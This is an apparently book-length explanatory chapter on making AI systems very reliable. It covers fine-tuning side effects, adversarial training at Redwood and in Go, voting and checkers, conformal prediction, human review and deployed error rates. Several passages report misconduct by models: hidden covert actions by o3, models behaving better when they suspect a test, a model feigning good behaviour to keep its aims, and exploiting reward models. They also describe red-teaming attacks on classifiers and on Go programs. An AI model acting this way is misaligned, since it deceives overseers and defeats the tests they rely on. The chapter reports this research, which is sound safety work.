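Fine-tuning can also make a model worse on unfamiliar inputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting pretrained image classifiers. Full fine-tuning changes all the parameters, while linear probing trains only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on familiar kinds of image and 59% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 83% and 66% for linear probing.

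For example, suppose a flat's value is twice the sum of its indoor area *x* and its balcony area *y*. A pretrained network already computes the useful feature *x* + *y*, so its last layer only has to learn to multiply by 2. No flat in the fine-tuning data has a balcony. Linear probing learns the multiplier 2 from the indoor areas, and the network then values flats with balconies correctly too.

Full fine-tuning changes the feature and the multiplier together. If the multiplier starts at zero and training proceeds in very small steps, the multiplier ends at about 1.25 and the feature becomes 1.6*x* + *y*. Flats without balconies still get the right value, because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. But the network now adds 1.25 for each square metre of balcony instead of 2. Training left the weight on *y* unchanged, since *y* was always zero, but it changed the multiplier applied to *y*.

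Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for simple two-layer networks, and found that stopping training early does not solve the problem. They propose training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, the first step already gives the right answer, so the second doesn't distort the pretrained features. In their experiments, this method's accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher than ordinary fine-tuning's on familiar images and 10 points higher on shifted ones. Full fine-tuning was still better than linear probing when the pretrained features were poor or the shift was small.

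At about the same time, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues found another remedy, averaging the parameters of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks. Later work on language models found much stranger side effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can evidently change behaviour far outside it, and a test of the task itself would miss those changes.

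### Redwood's attempt at very high reliability

Ordinary fine-tuning seldom includes the inputs that cause the rarest failures, so some researchers search for them. Adversarial training means finding inputs on which a model fails, training it on them and repeating the search. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes Redwood Research's attempt to reach very high reliability this way. The attempt involved the text generator that Vance cited as the most reliable model.

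The task was to continue a story without injuring anyone. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A second network, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system rejected the sentence and tried another. An accepted sentence that introduced an injury counted as a failure.

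The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 passages that contractors had labelled, then carried out three rounds of attack:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier considered safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which gave another 12,514.
- Contractors used software that suggested edits, which gave another 4,904.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the attacks so far. To make the comparison fair, they removed one ordinary passage for every attack they added.

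The researchers set the final threshold at about 0.2%, so the system rejected any sentence with even a slight chance of describing an injury. It wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. This mattered little, because the generator could try again and people liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. The same approach would not work for a driving system, which cannot refuse a quarter of the junctions it reaches.

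Ziegler and colleagues then collected 100,033 new passages without searching for difficult ones. People labelled 2,447 of them injurious, and the final classifier missed two of these. That is a failure rate of about 0.08% of the injurious passages, or 0.002% of all the passages.

| Opportunities to fail | Number | Failure rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passages | 100,033 | 1 in 50,000 | 4.7 |
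| Passages the filter accepted | about 74,000 | 1 in 37,000 | 4.6 |
| Injurious passages | 2,447 | 1 in 1,200 | 3.1 |

Without a filter, one passage in 41 would have been injurious, so the filter added about three nines. But the original classifier, before any adversarial training, also missed only two, so the reliability on ordinary inputs came from the first round of fine-tuning and the strict threshold. With two failures in 100,033 passages, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 16,000, at 95% confidence.

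Adversarial training made deliberate attacks harder. The average time contractors took to defeat the classifier rose from 13 minutes for the original to 26 for the final one when they had the editing software, and from 20 minutes to 44 when they didn't. The failures they found also became less blatant, at least in a small sample that one researcher rated without knowing which classifier each passage had fooled. The worst passage that fooled the original classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that fooled the final one only implied that somebody's father had died earlier.

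The team later concluded that its first announcement had been too positive. The team had hoped for a system that never described an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and fell well short. One researcher took only about 40 minutes to write a passage describing a graphic death that the final classifier rated 0.1% likely to be injurious. The classifier also learned little from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it accepted more than 99% of a held-out set of edited passages, although people had labelled about two thirds of them injurious.

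The team suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the contractors' style, which would make their attacks harder without making the classifier better at noticing injuries. Most of the contractors' examples were also borderline cases, so the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team thought that a larger model, more frequent retraining and more blatant examples might have helped, so it did not claim to have shown that adversarial training can't work.

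### Christiano's argument for worst-case training

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano originally proposed Redwood's project. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler explains that Christiano divides the problem of making powerful AI safe into two parts. The first is oversight, which means judging whether an action is good in order to give the right training signal, and this can be hard. The second is avoiding catastrophe, because even with a perfect judge, a system might behave well throughout training and then do something disastrous in a rare situation.

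Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance is not enough if a single failure could do irreversible damage. He proposed aiming for a model that never gives an output that a capable overseer would recognise as catastrophic. This goal is much easier than never making a mistake. He called a failure benign if it comes from incompetence, as when a translator confuses two words, and malign if the system uses its abilities to do harm, as when an agent hides its errors from its supervisor.

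Most of the Redwood classifier's failures were benign ones, in which it did not understand that a sentence described an injury. The team later suggested studying catastrophes that only a competent system could cause, such as breaking into a data centre. Recognising every injury in fiction takes a great deal of knowledge, whereas a model can avoid breaking into a data centre simply by not attempting it. If training can give a model the right incentive, very high reliability might be easier to achieve against malign failures than against ordinary mistakes.

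Christiano suggested training an adversary to search for inputs that cause these failures, and then training the model on those inputs. He said the plan's main weakness is that some failures may take too long to find. If finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds, a year of searching would find about two dozen failures, and a thousand times as much searching would find only about ten more. A model in wide use will receive far more inputs than any search can cover, so it could still fail on one that the adversary missed.

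Loosening the adversary's task can make the search easier. In Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, the adversary can describe a kind of situation instead of constructing an exact input, and an overseer judges how the model would probably behave in it. For example, nobody can show a model a convincing stock-market crash of 2040, but an overseer who could inspect the model's reasoning might be able to predict what it would do in one. Hubinger also discusses a model that learns to appear well behaved so that training will leave its real aims unchanged. An adversary that only observes behaviour might never catch such a model.

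Christiano also suggested mathematical proof and transparency, which means inspecting the computations inside a network. He reasoned that only the parts of a network that training exercises become skilled, so skilled misbehaviour should rely on parts that are already active on ordinary training data. Inspectors might therefore find the misbehaviour without first finding the input that triggers it. But if developers repeatedly train away the failures that inspectors can see, the remaining failures may be ones that inspectors can't understand.

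Even if worst-case performance matters, it may be impossible to know when the search for failures is complete. If an adversary finds nothing, the model may be safe or the adversary may be weak. ARC, the research group that Christiano founded, now proposes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low. This would give developers a numerical target, but the estimator must stay accurate while training lowers its estimate. ARC says that parts of this research plan may not work.

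### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The board game Go is a good test of adversarial training because the rules are simple, the best programs play far better than people, and the winner is always clear. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. The opponent played badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by exploiting its misjudgment of certain ring-shaped groups of stones, a mistake people can easily learn to avoid.

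Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was training that KataGo's developers had already done on positions that showed the weakness. The second was nine rounds in which a version of KataGo and an attacker took turns to train against each other. The third was a new program built with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows how often the attackers won and how many steps of search the program used per move. About 64 steps are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

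| Defence | New attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known positions | New kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known positions | Variant of the old attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Different kind of network | Variant of the old attack | 65,536 | 78% |

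The new kind of attack took only 6% as much computing as training the program it defeated, and the separately trained attacker took less than 5%.

Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on. During the nine rounds, the program quickly learned to beat the latest attacker more than 95% of the time. But it did not learn the general rule about ring-shaped groups, and it lost again to slightly different rings that look much the same to a person. The program had seen many examples in which such groups decided the game, so a shortage of relevant data does not obviously explain the failure.

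The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 steps per move. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might still produce a robust program. Their attackers could also query the program without limit, whereas a driverless car does not usually face anyone searching for its weaknesses. The results therefore give the strongest evidence about systems that face determined attackers. For other systems, they show that a network can play extremely well on average and still miss a simple rule.

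### Large reductions that stop short of zero

Recent work on language models has had more success but has not eliminated the failures. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, then tested the defender with three established attack methods that adapt to their target. Two of these produce readable text, the main kind of attack the defence was meant to stop, and their success rates fell from 45% to 7% and from 49% to 10%. The third is not limited to readable text, and its success rate fell only from 62% to 25%. An earlier defence did slightly better against the third method (23%) but much worse against the other two.

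*GPT-Red* (2026) used a similar contest to train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The attacker kept finding new strategies, and the defender kept learning to resist them. The defender's robustness also rose fairly steadily on tests outside the contest, which is better evidence of general improvement than success against the training attacks alone. Training a new attacker against the finished model, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go, is an even stricter test.

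Some training targets a model's own misconduct rather than attacks by others. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an attempt to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding important information from a user. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason, before acting, about written principles against such behaviour. Across varied tests, its rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. This is a gain of 1.5 nines, but it leaves one covert action in 250 opportunities. The tests were designed to tempt the model, so neither rate applies to ordinary use.

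The researchers also found that the model behaved better when its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use. For example, if a hypothetical model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, a measured misbehaviour rate of 0.4% implies a rate of 4% when it thinks the situation is real. This concern is widespread. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* includes a warning that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

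### Do larger models gain more?

Even programs that are superhuman in narrow fields have been easy to exploit. For this reason, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, questions an assumption AI safety researchers have often made, that systems would naturally become robust as they became more capable. More recent evidence on whether larger models are more robust is mixed.

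*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that each tenfold increase in an image classifier's parameters lowered the average success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. The rate for the best large models was below 15%. However, most of these attacks were random changes, masks or unusual versions of a picture, rather than searches for a particular model's weaknesses. The fitted line would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, so it must flatten before then unless larger models become perfect. It therefore can't be used to estimate how many nines of reliability scale would add.

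*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues that language models with larger capacity are better at resisting tampering with the examples in their prompts. In a comparison of 21 models, those that performed poorly on untampered prompts had almost no resistance. Larger models were not always more resistant. For example, one model with 1.3 billion parameters tolerated less tampering than a related model with 590 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that larger models took more computing to attack but were not correspondingly more robust. Part of the increase comes from running the larger model itself, which an attacker with a large budget can pay for.

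Reward models do not reliably become more robust with size either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. This matters for fine-tuning with human ratings because a language model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model that scores its answers.

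*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models benefit more from adversarial training, which the comparisons above don't show. It used models with about 8 million to 14 billion parameters. Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another about a fiftieth of its size.

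With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness. But they needed more computation, because each example takes more to process in a large model. Larger models are therefore a better choice when failures are hard to find, as they were for Redwood's contractors, and smaller ones when computation is the main limit. Larger models were also often better at resisting kinds of attack they had not trained on.

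Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size they studied, doubling the computing used for the defender's training meant the attacker needed more computing to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much. If both sides doubled their computing, the attacker gained. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so the defender might eventually have the advantage with much larger models. In the spam experiment illustrating this trend, the target was an attack success rate of 2%, which corresponds to 98% reliability under attack, less than two nines (99%).

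## Reaching higher reliability with checks around the model

Training does not prevent every failure, so engineers add safeguards around the network. They normally start by limiting what the network has to do, which is cheap, and leave human review until last because it is slow and expensive.

### Narrowing and splitting the task

Suppose 95% of the letters a bank receives are routine, and its model mishandles one in 10,000 of these and one in 100 of the rest. The overall failure rate is about one in 1,700, and most of the failures come from the unusual letters. If the bank uses the model only for routine letters, the model's failure rate falls to one in 10,000 without further training. The bank then needs a way to recognise routine letters, but this is often easier than answering them. The bank can also restrict the model to choosing among replies that staff have approved. This prevents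 it from inventing an interest rate, though it may still pick the wrong reply.

Long tasks stay difficult even when they are narrow, because an agent that can't repair its mistakes has to get every step right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split the Towers of Hanoi puzzle so that each call to a language model handled a single step. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time could usually write out a whole solution for five or six disks, but not for many more.

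The MAKER system gives each model call the rules, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the new position, which a program passes to the next call. Each call leaves out the rest of the history, so a long record can't affect the model's answer, and the error rate per step stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. Splitting the task into steps is not enough by itself, since a model that gets 99.9% of steps right would still make about a thousand mistakes in a million steps. But it lets developers catch a mistake before the next step builds on it.

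### Exact checkers

Sometimes a computer can check a step exactly. In the Towers of Hanoi, a few lines of code can reject any move that puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Tests serve a similar purpose for software, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks every inference in a mathematical proof. If a checker accepts only right answers, a system can sample answers from the model until one passes, and the model's error rate affects only how many attempts that takes.

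Many checkers also accept some wrong answers. Suppose each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts every right answer and a share *f* of wrong ones. The failure rate among accepted answers is then

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *f*, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, is 0.1% and the model is right 90% of the time, about one accepted answer in 9,000 is wrong. If the model is right only 1% of the time, about one accepted answer in 11 is wrong with the same checker, because many more of the attempts are wrong. Retrying a hard problem until an answer passes will therefore sometimes produce a wrong answer that the checker fails to catch.

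Tests have such gaps because they cover only the inputs somebody tried. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students each write a program to decide whether radar signals came from an incoming missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. In a million further tests, 21 of the 27 programs failed at least once, and the worst failed on almost 1% of inputs. This is consistent with the rule of three, by which 200 passes show only that a failure rate is below 1.5%.

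A proof covers every input, but it shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a proof assistant will confirm it. The developer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. Nobody knows how to write an equally complete specification of a good letter to a customer, so an exact checker can check only parts of the letter, such as whether it quotes the right balance.

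### Voting on every step

When no exact checker is available, developers can ask the model several times and compare its answers. MAKER does this at every step, sampling until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are very long or break the required format, for example by leaving a disk out of the position.

Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins is

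1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The reason is that each sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead can be paired with one in which the right and wrong votes are swapped, so the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, which makes it (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as probable as the second. This ratio is the same for every pair, so the right answer's odds of winning are (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* to 1.

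With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, voting picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps, so a run of 1,048,575 steps has about a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error. A much weaker model, with *p* = 0.9, would have a better than 95% chance of a perfect run with a lead of eight votes.

Voting adds a lot of reliability for little computation. At *p* = 0.999, raising the required lead *k* by one vote cuts the error rate per step about a thousandfold, so a task a thousand times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required *k* therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, and the total computation grows as *s* ln *s*. This scaling depends on keeping the steps small. If each call handled 10,000 moves, only about one answer in 22,000 would be entirely correct, and collecting enough matching answers would take far more computation.

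Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and *k* = 3. Voting produced the correct move at every step. Most steps needed only the minimum three votes, but step 10,241 took 18 rounds. Each peg's disks were listed from bottom to top, and on this step the model often read one list from the wrong end. It then tried to move disk 13 onto a peg with disk 2 on top. A checker for illegal moves would have rejected that move.

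Discarding suspicious answers also helped. About one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the run. The actual number was much higher without the discarding rule and fell when the rule was used.

### When the most common answer is wrong

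The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the solution strategy in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Every step also had one exact right answer, which made votes easy to compare. Votes would be harder to compare on a task such as writing to a customer, because two good letters will almost never match word for word.

In a smaller experiment, the model decided how to split up multiplications, with voting on both the proposed splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that a model can plan the steps as well as carry them out, though only for a task with a well-known method.

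Independence is a more serious assumption, because voting makes the most common answer more likely to win whether or not it is right. Suppose that on one step in 100,000, the model is wrong 90% of the time. A run of 1,048,575 steps contains about ten such steps. With *k* = 3, the right answer wins on each of them only once in 730 attempts, so the run will almost certainly get about ten steps wrong. Raising *k* makes the right answer even less likely to win. The developer would probably not notice the problem beforehand, since these steps lower the model's average accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

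Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and it got no step wrong both times. But a sample of that size would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten bad steps. The full run's success shows that voting could overcome every difficult step in this puzzle. The researchers warn, however, that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long task.

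*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested MAKER's voting rule on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping along a row. The model was again given the strategy. With voting, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting solved the 224-move version in every run and the 288-move version in 96% of runs, but it never solved the 255-move version. That version contains steps that the model gets wrong more than half the time, and extra votes can't correct them.

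Their remedy samples several answers to each step and accepts the answer if they all match. Otherwise, the model works out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it, and the system votes on what those longer answers imply for the current step. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which can help the model detect the error. With this remedy, GPT-5.2 solved all three versions every time. But if the model gave the same wrong answer in every sample, the system would accept it.

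*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) states that as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. To get past that limit, a developer needs a source of answers that makes different mistakes.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

An earlier attempt to get different mistakes was to have people write the same program separately. Knight and Leveson ran 27 such programs through a million tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

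The students came from two universities and were told not to discuss the work, but programs from both universities shared the same faults. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the shared faults. People working separately make the same mistakes on the harder parts of a problem.

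In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They varied the model, agent software and programming language, and 48 programs passed the initial 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, these programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

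Voting still reduced the average failure rate, from 387 inputs per million for a single program to 131 for a group of three, a gain of about half a nine. A group could outvote the worst program, which failed more than 10,000 times, but it couldn't correct a mistake that two of its three members shared. Some other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles, which voting can't resolve.

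The gain was also modest in a broader test. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

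A standard formula estimates how much independent information *n* votes contain if the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*:

effective number of votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

This never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however large *n* becomes, so a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones (*Odds Law*, 2026). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on judging which of two answers was better. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. On a second set of questions, the majority vote did worse than the average judge (68% compared with 71%).

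Stronger models seem to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other. If a model grades answers by comparing them with its own answers, it will accept a wrong answer when it has made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models weaker than themselves.

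Label errors may explain part of this pattern. When the reference answer is wrong, good models that agree on the right answer are all marked wrong, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes that a few bad labels would matter little. For the best models, the true correlation could be noticeably lower than 0.56, but voting would add many nines of reliability only if it were close to zero.

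Adding voters can even lower accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. A perfect checker choosing among the same answers would have scored 98.4%, because at least one model was right on that share of the questions. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt to make a model's errors more varied. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that a related idea, giving each voter a different reasoning strategy, did not work in competition mathematics.

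Testing can hardly establish independence at very low failure rates, so a developer would need another reason to assume it. Butler and Finelli thought general arguments were too weak to provide one (*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*).

### Declining to answer

Disagreement is still a useful warning, even when it doesn't show which output is right. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two different programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected itself and the crew used backup procedures. In a similar Swedish railway system, disagreement turned the signals red. Abstaining like this requires a safe alternative, and an aircraft in flight can't simply stop as a train usually can.

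A single model can abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. Suppose a bank's model gives a confidence of 99.99% for 9,000 of 10,000 letters, 99% for another 900 and 70% for the last 100, and that these figures are accurate. The bank can then choose how many letters to send to its staff by setting the threshold.

| Letters the model answers | Letters sent to staff | Expected errors by the model | Failure rate per answer |
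|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 39.9 | 1 in 250 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 9.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1 in 10,000 |

Passing on a tenth of the letters adds 1.6 nines of reliability. Redwood's injury filter made a similar trade with its strict threshold. But a threshold can't remove errors that the model makes with high confidence. The bank would also have to verify that the confident answers are 99.99% accurate, which by the rule of three means checking about 30,000 of them and finding no mistakes.

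Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's confidence being accurate. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the 1990s onwards. Suppose the bank's model assigns each letter to one of 20 departments. The bank takes 999 letters that the model has not trained on, finds the right department for each, and records the probability the model gave that department. It then takes the tenth lowest of these probabilities, say 3%. For each new letter, the system lists every department with a probability of at least 3%. This list will include the right department at least 99% of the time.

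The proof is short. If the new letter comes from the same source as the other 999, the probability of its right department is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The list leaves that department out only if it ranks among the lowest ten, which happens at most 10 times in 1,000. In general, with *n* test letters and a permitted miss rate of *α*, the bank uses the probability at position *α*(*n* + 1) from the bottom, rounded down, and

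chance that the list contains the right answer ≥ 1 − *α*

The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the old and new letters is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this condition, so the guarantee no longer holds if, for example, a new tax law changes what customers write about.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all letters. The list could be wrong for every letter about inheritance, as long as those letters make up no more than 1% of the total. Suppose the bank acts automatically when the list contains a single department, and this happens for a fifth of letters. If all the wrong lists fall in that fifth, 5% of the automatic decisions are wrong, even though the 99% guarantee holds.

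Guaranteeing a very low miss rate also takes a very large sample. For *α* = 1 in a million, position *α*(*n* + 1) is below 1 unless the bank has at least 999,999 test letters. With fewer, the method can guarantee that miss rate only by listing every department. Conformal prediction is a good way to decide when to ask for help, but it doesn't remove the need for extensive testing for rare failures.

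### Human review

A person can notice problems that a specification doesn't cover, such as a polite and accurate letter to a customer who has just died. Several people may also give more independent opinions than several models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, according to the paper.

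But people get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything learn to stop looking sooner. Attention also fades with time. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth found that people who watched a clock-like dial for occasional irregular jumps missed more of them after the first half hour.

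A reviewer who misses 30% of errors adds only about half a nine of reliability. If the model makes one mistake in 10,000 answers and each answer takes a minute to read, a full-time reviewer will see about one mistake a month, far fewer than in Wolfe's experiment. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot than the ones training removed.

Reviewers do better if the system sends them only doubtful cases. In the bank's example, the 1,000 least certain letters contain 39 expected errors, or one in 26. If staff miss 20% of these, about eight remain, and the unread letters contain roughly one more. If staff instead read all 10,000 letters, which is ten times as much work, and miss 30% of the errors, about 12 remain.

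Another remedy is to plant errors. Airport security systems add false images of weapons to the X-rays of some bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A bank could plant errors in letters in the same way. The resulting estimate of missed errors is realistic only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

Review also takes time. A bank can hold a letter until somebody has read it, and a driverless car that has stopped safely can wait for remote assistance, but there is no time for review when a child runs out in front of a moving car.

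## How deployed language models and agents fail

Once people are using a model, its operator can check real conversations instead of test questions based on guesses about what people will ask. A popular service gives so many answers that another AI model usually decides which ones were wrong. The measured failure rate can depend as much on this grader and the choice of conversations as on the model being checked.

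### Factual errors

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared the two on past ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error. It warns that models do unusually badly on such conversations, so the results don't measure error rates in ordinary use.

OpenAI reported relative improvements for two earlier models on the same kind of sample. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes the company's claim that GPT-5.4's answers were 18% less likely than GPT-5.2's to contain an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement of only 3%. GPT-5.5's individual claims were more often correct, but it made more claims per answer.

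Aigazine reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, using an AI grader with web access. About 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, and 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. These figures are compatible, since an answer with seven claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, has about a 5.5% chance of containing an error. If the later improvements on flagged conversations carried over to ordinary ones, GPT-5.5 would still make a major error in about 4.6% of its answers, which is between one and two nines of reliability per answer.

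Small changes in method can change these figures a lot. In the test that Aigazine describes, GPT-5 Thinking got 1.1% of claims wrong and made a major error in 7.3% of answers. An earlier chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, puts the same model at 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of answers. Comparisons within the chart are safer. The older o3 model made a major error in 22% of answers there, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, a gain of about two thirds of a nine.

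Expert human graders have found more problems. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems, such as outdated or invented details. The 20% is more comparable to OpenAI's figure, and it is still more than three times GPT-5.2's rate. News is difficult for language models because the right answers keep changing.

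In medicine, Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from consultation notes written by a language model in experiments. The clinicians found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and rated 44% of these inventions as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. If inventions of any severity were spread randomly across sentences, a 20-sentence note would have about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one. Transcription can also introduce errors. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) found that Whisper, an OpenAI speech model used in some medical products, invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of audio clips. The clips came from interviews, many with people who have a language disorder, so the rate in a clinic may differ.

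### Counts without a denominator

Courts keep finding filings that cite cases made up by language models. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about such filings contained several hundred by the end of 2025. This count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. It could rise because the tools got worse, more lawyers used them, or judges started checking.

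The same problem affects counts of damage by AI agents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That would be one failure in about 5,300 tasks if the agents had carried out a million tasks in total, but one in about 53 million if they had carried out 10 billion. The list can include only cases that somebody noticed and reported. Cyera also sells products that protect against this kind of damage. Such a list can help people learn what can go wrong, but it can't show whether agents are becoming more reliable.

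### Small rates at a large scale

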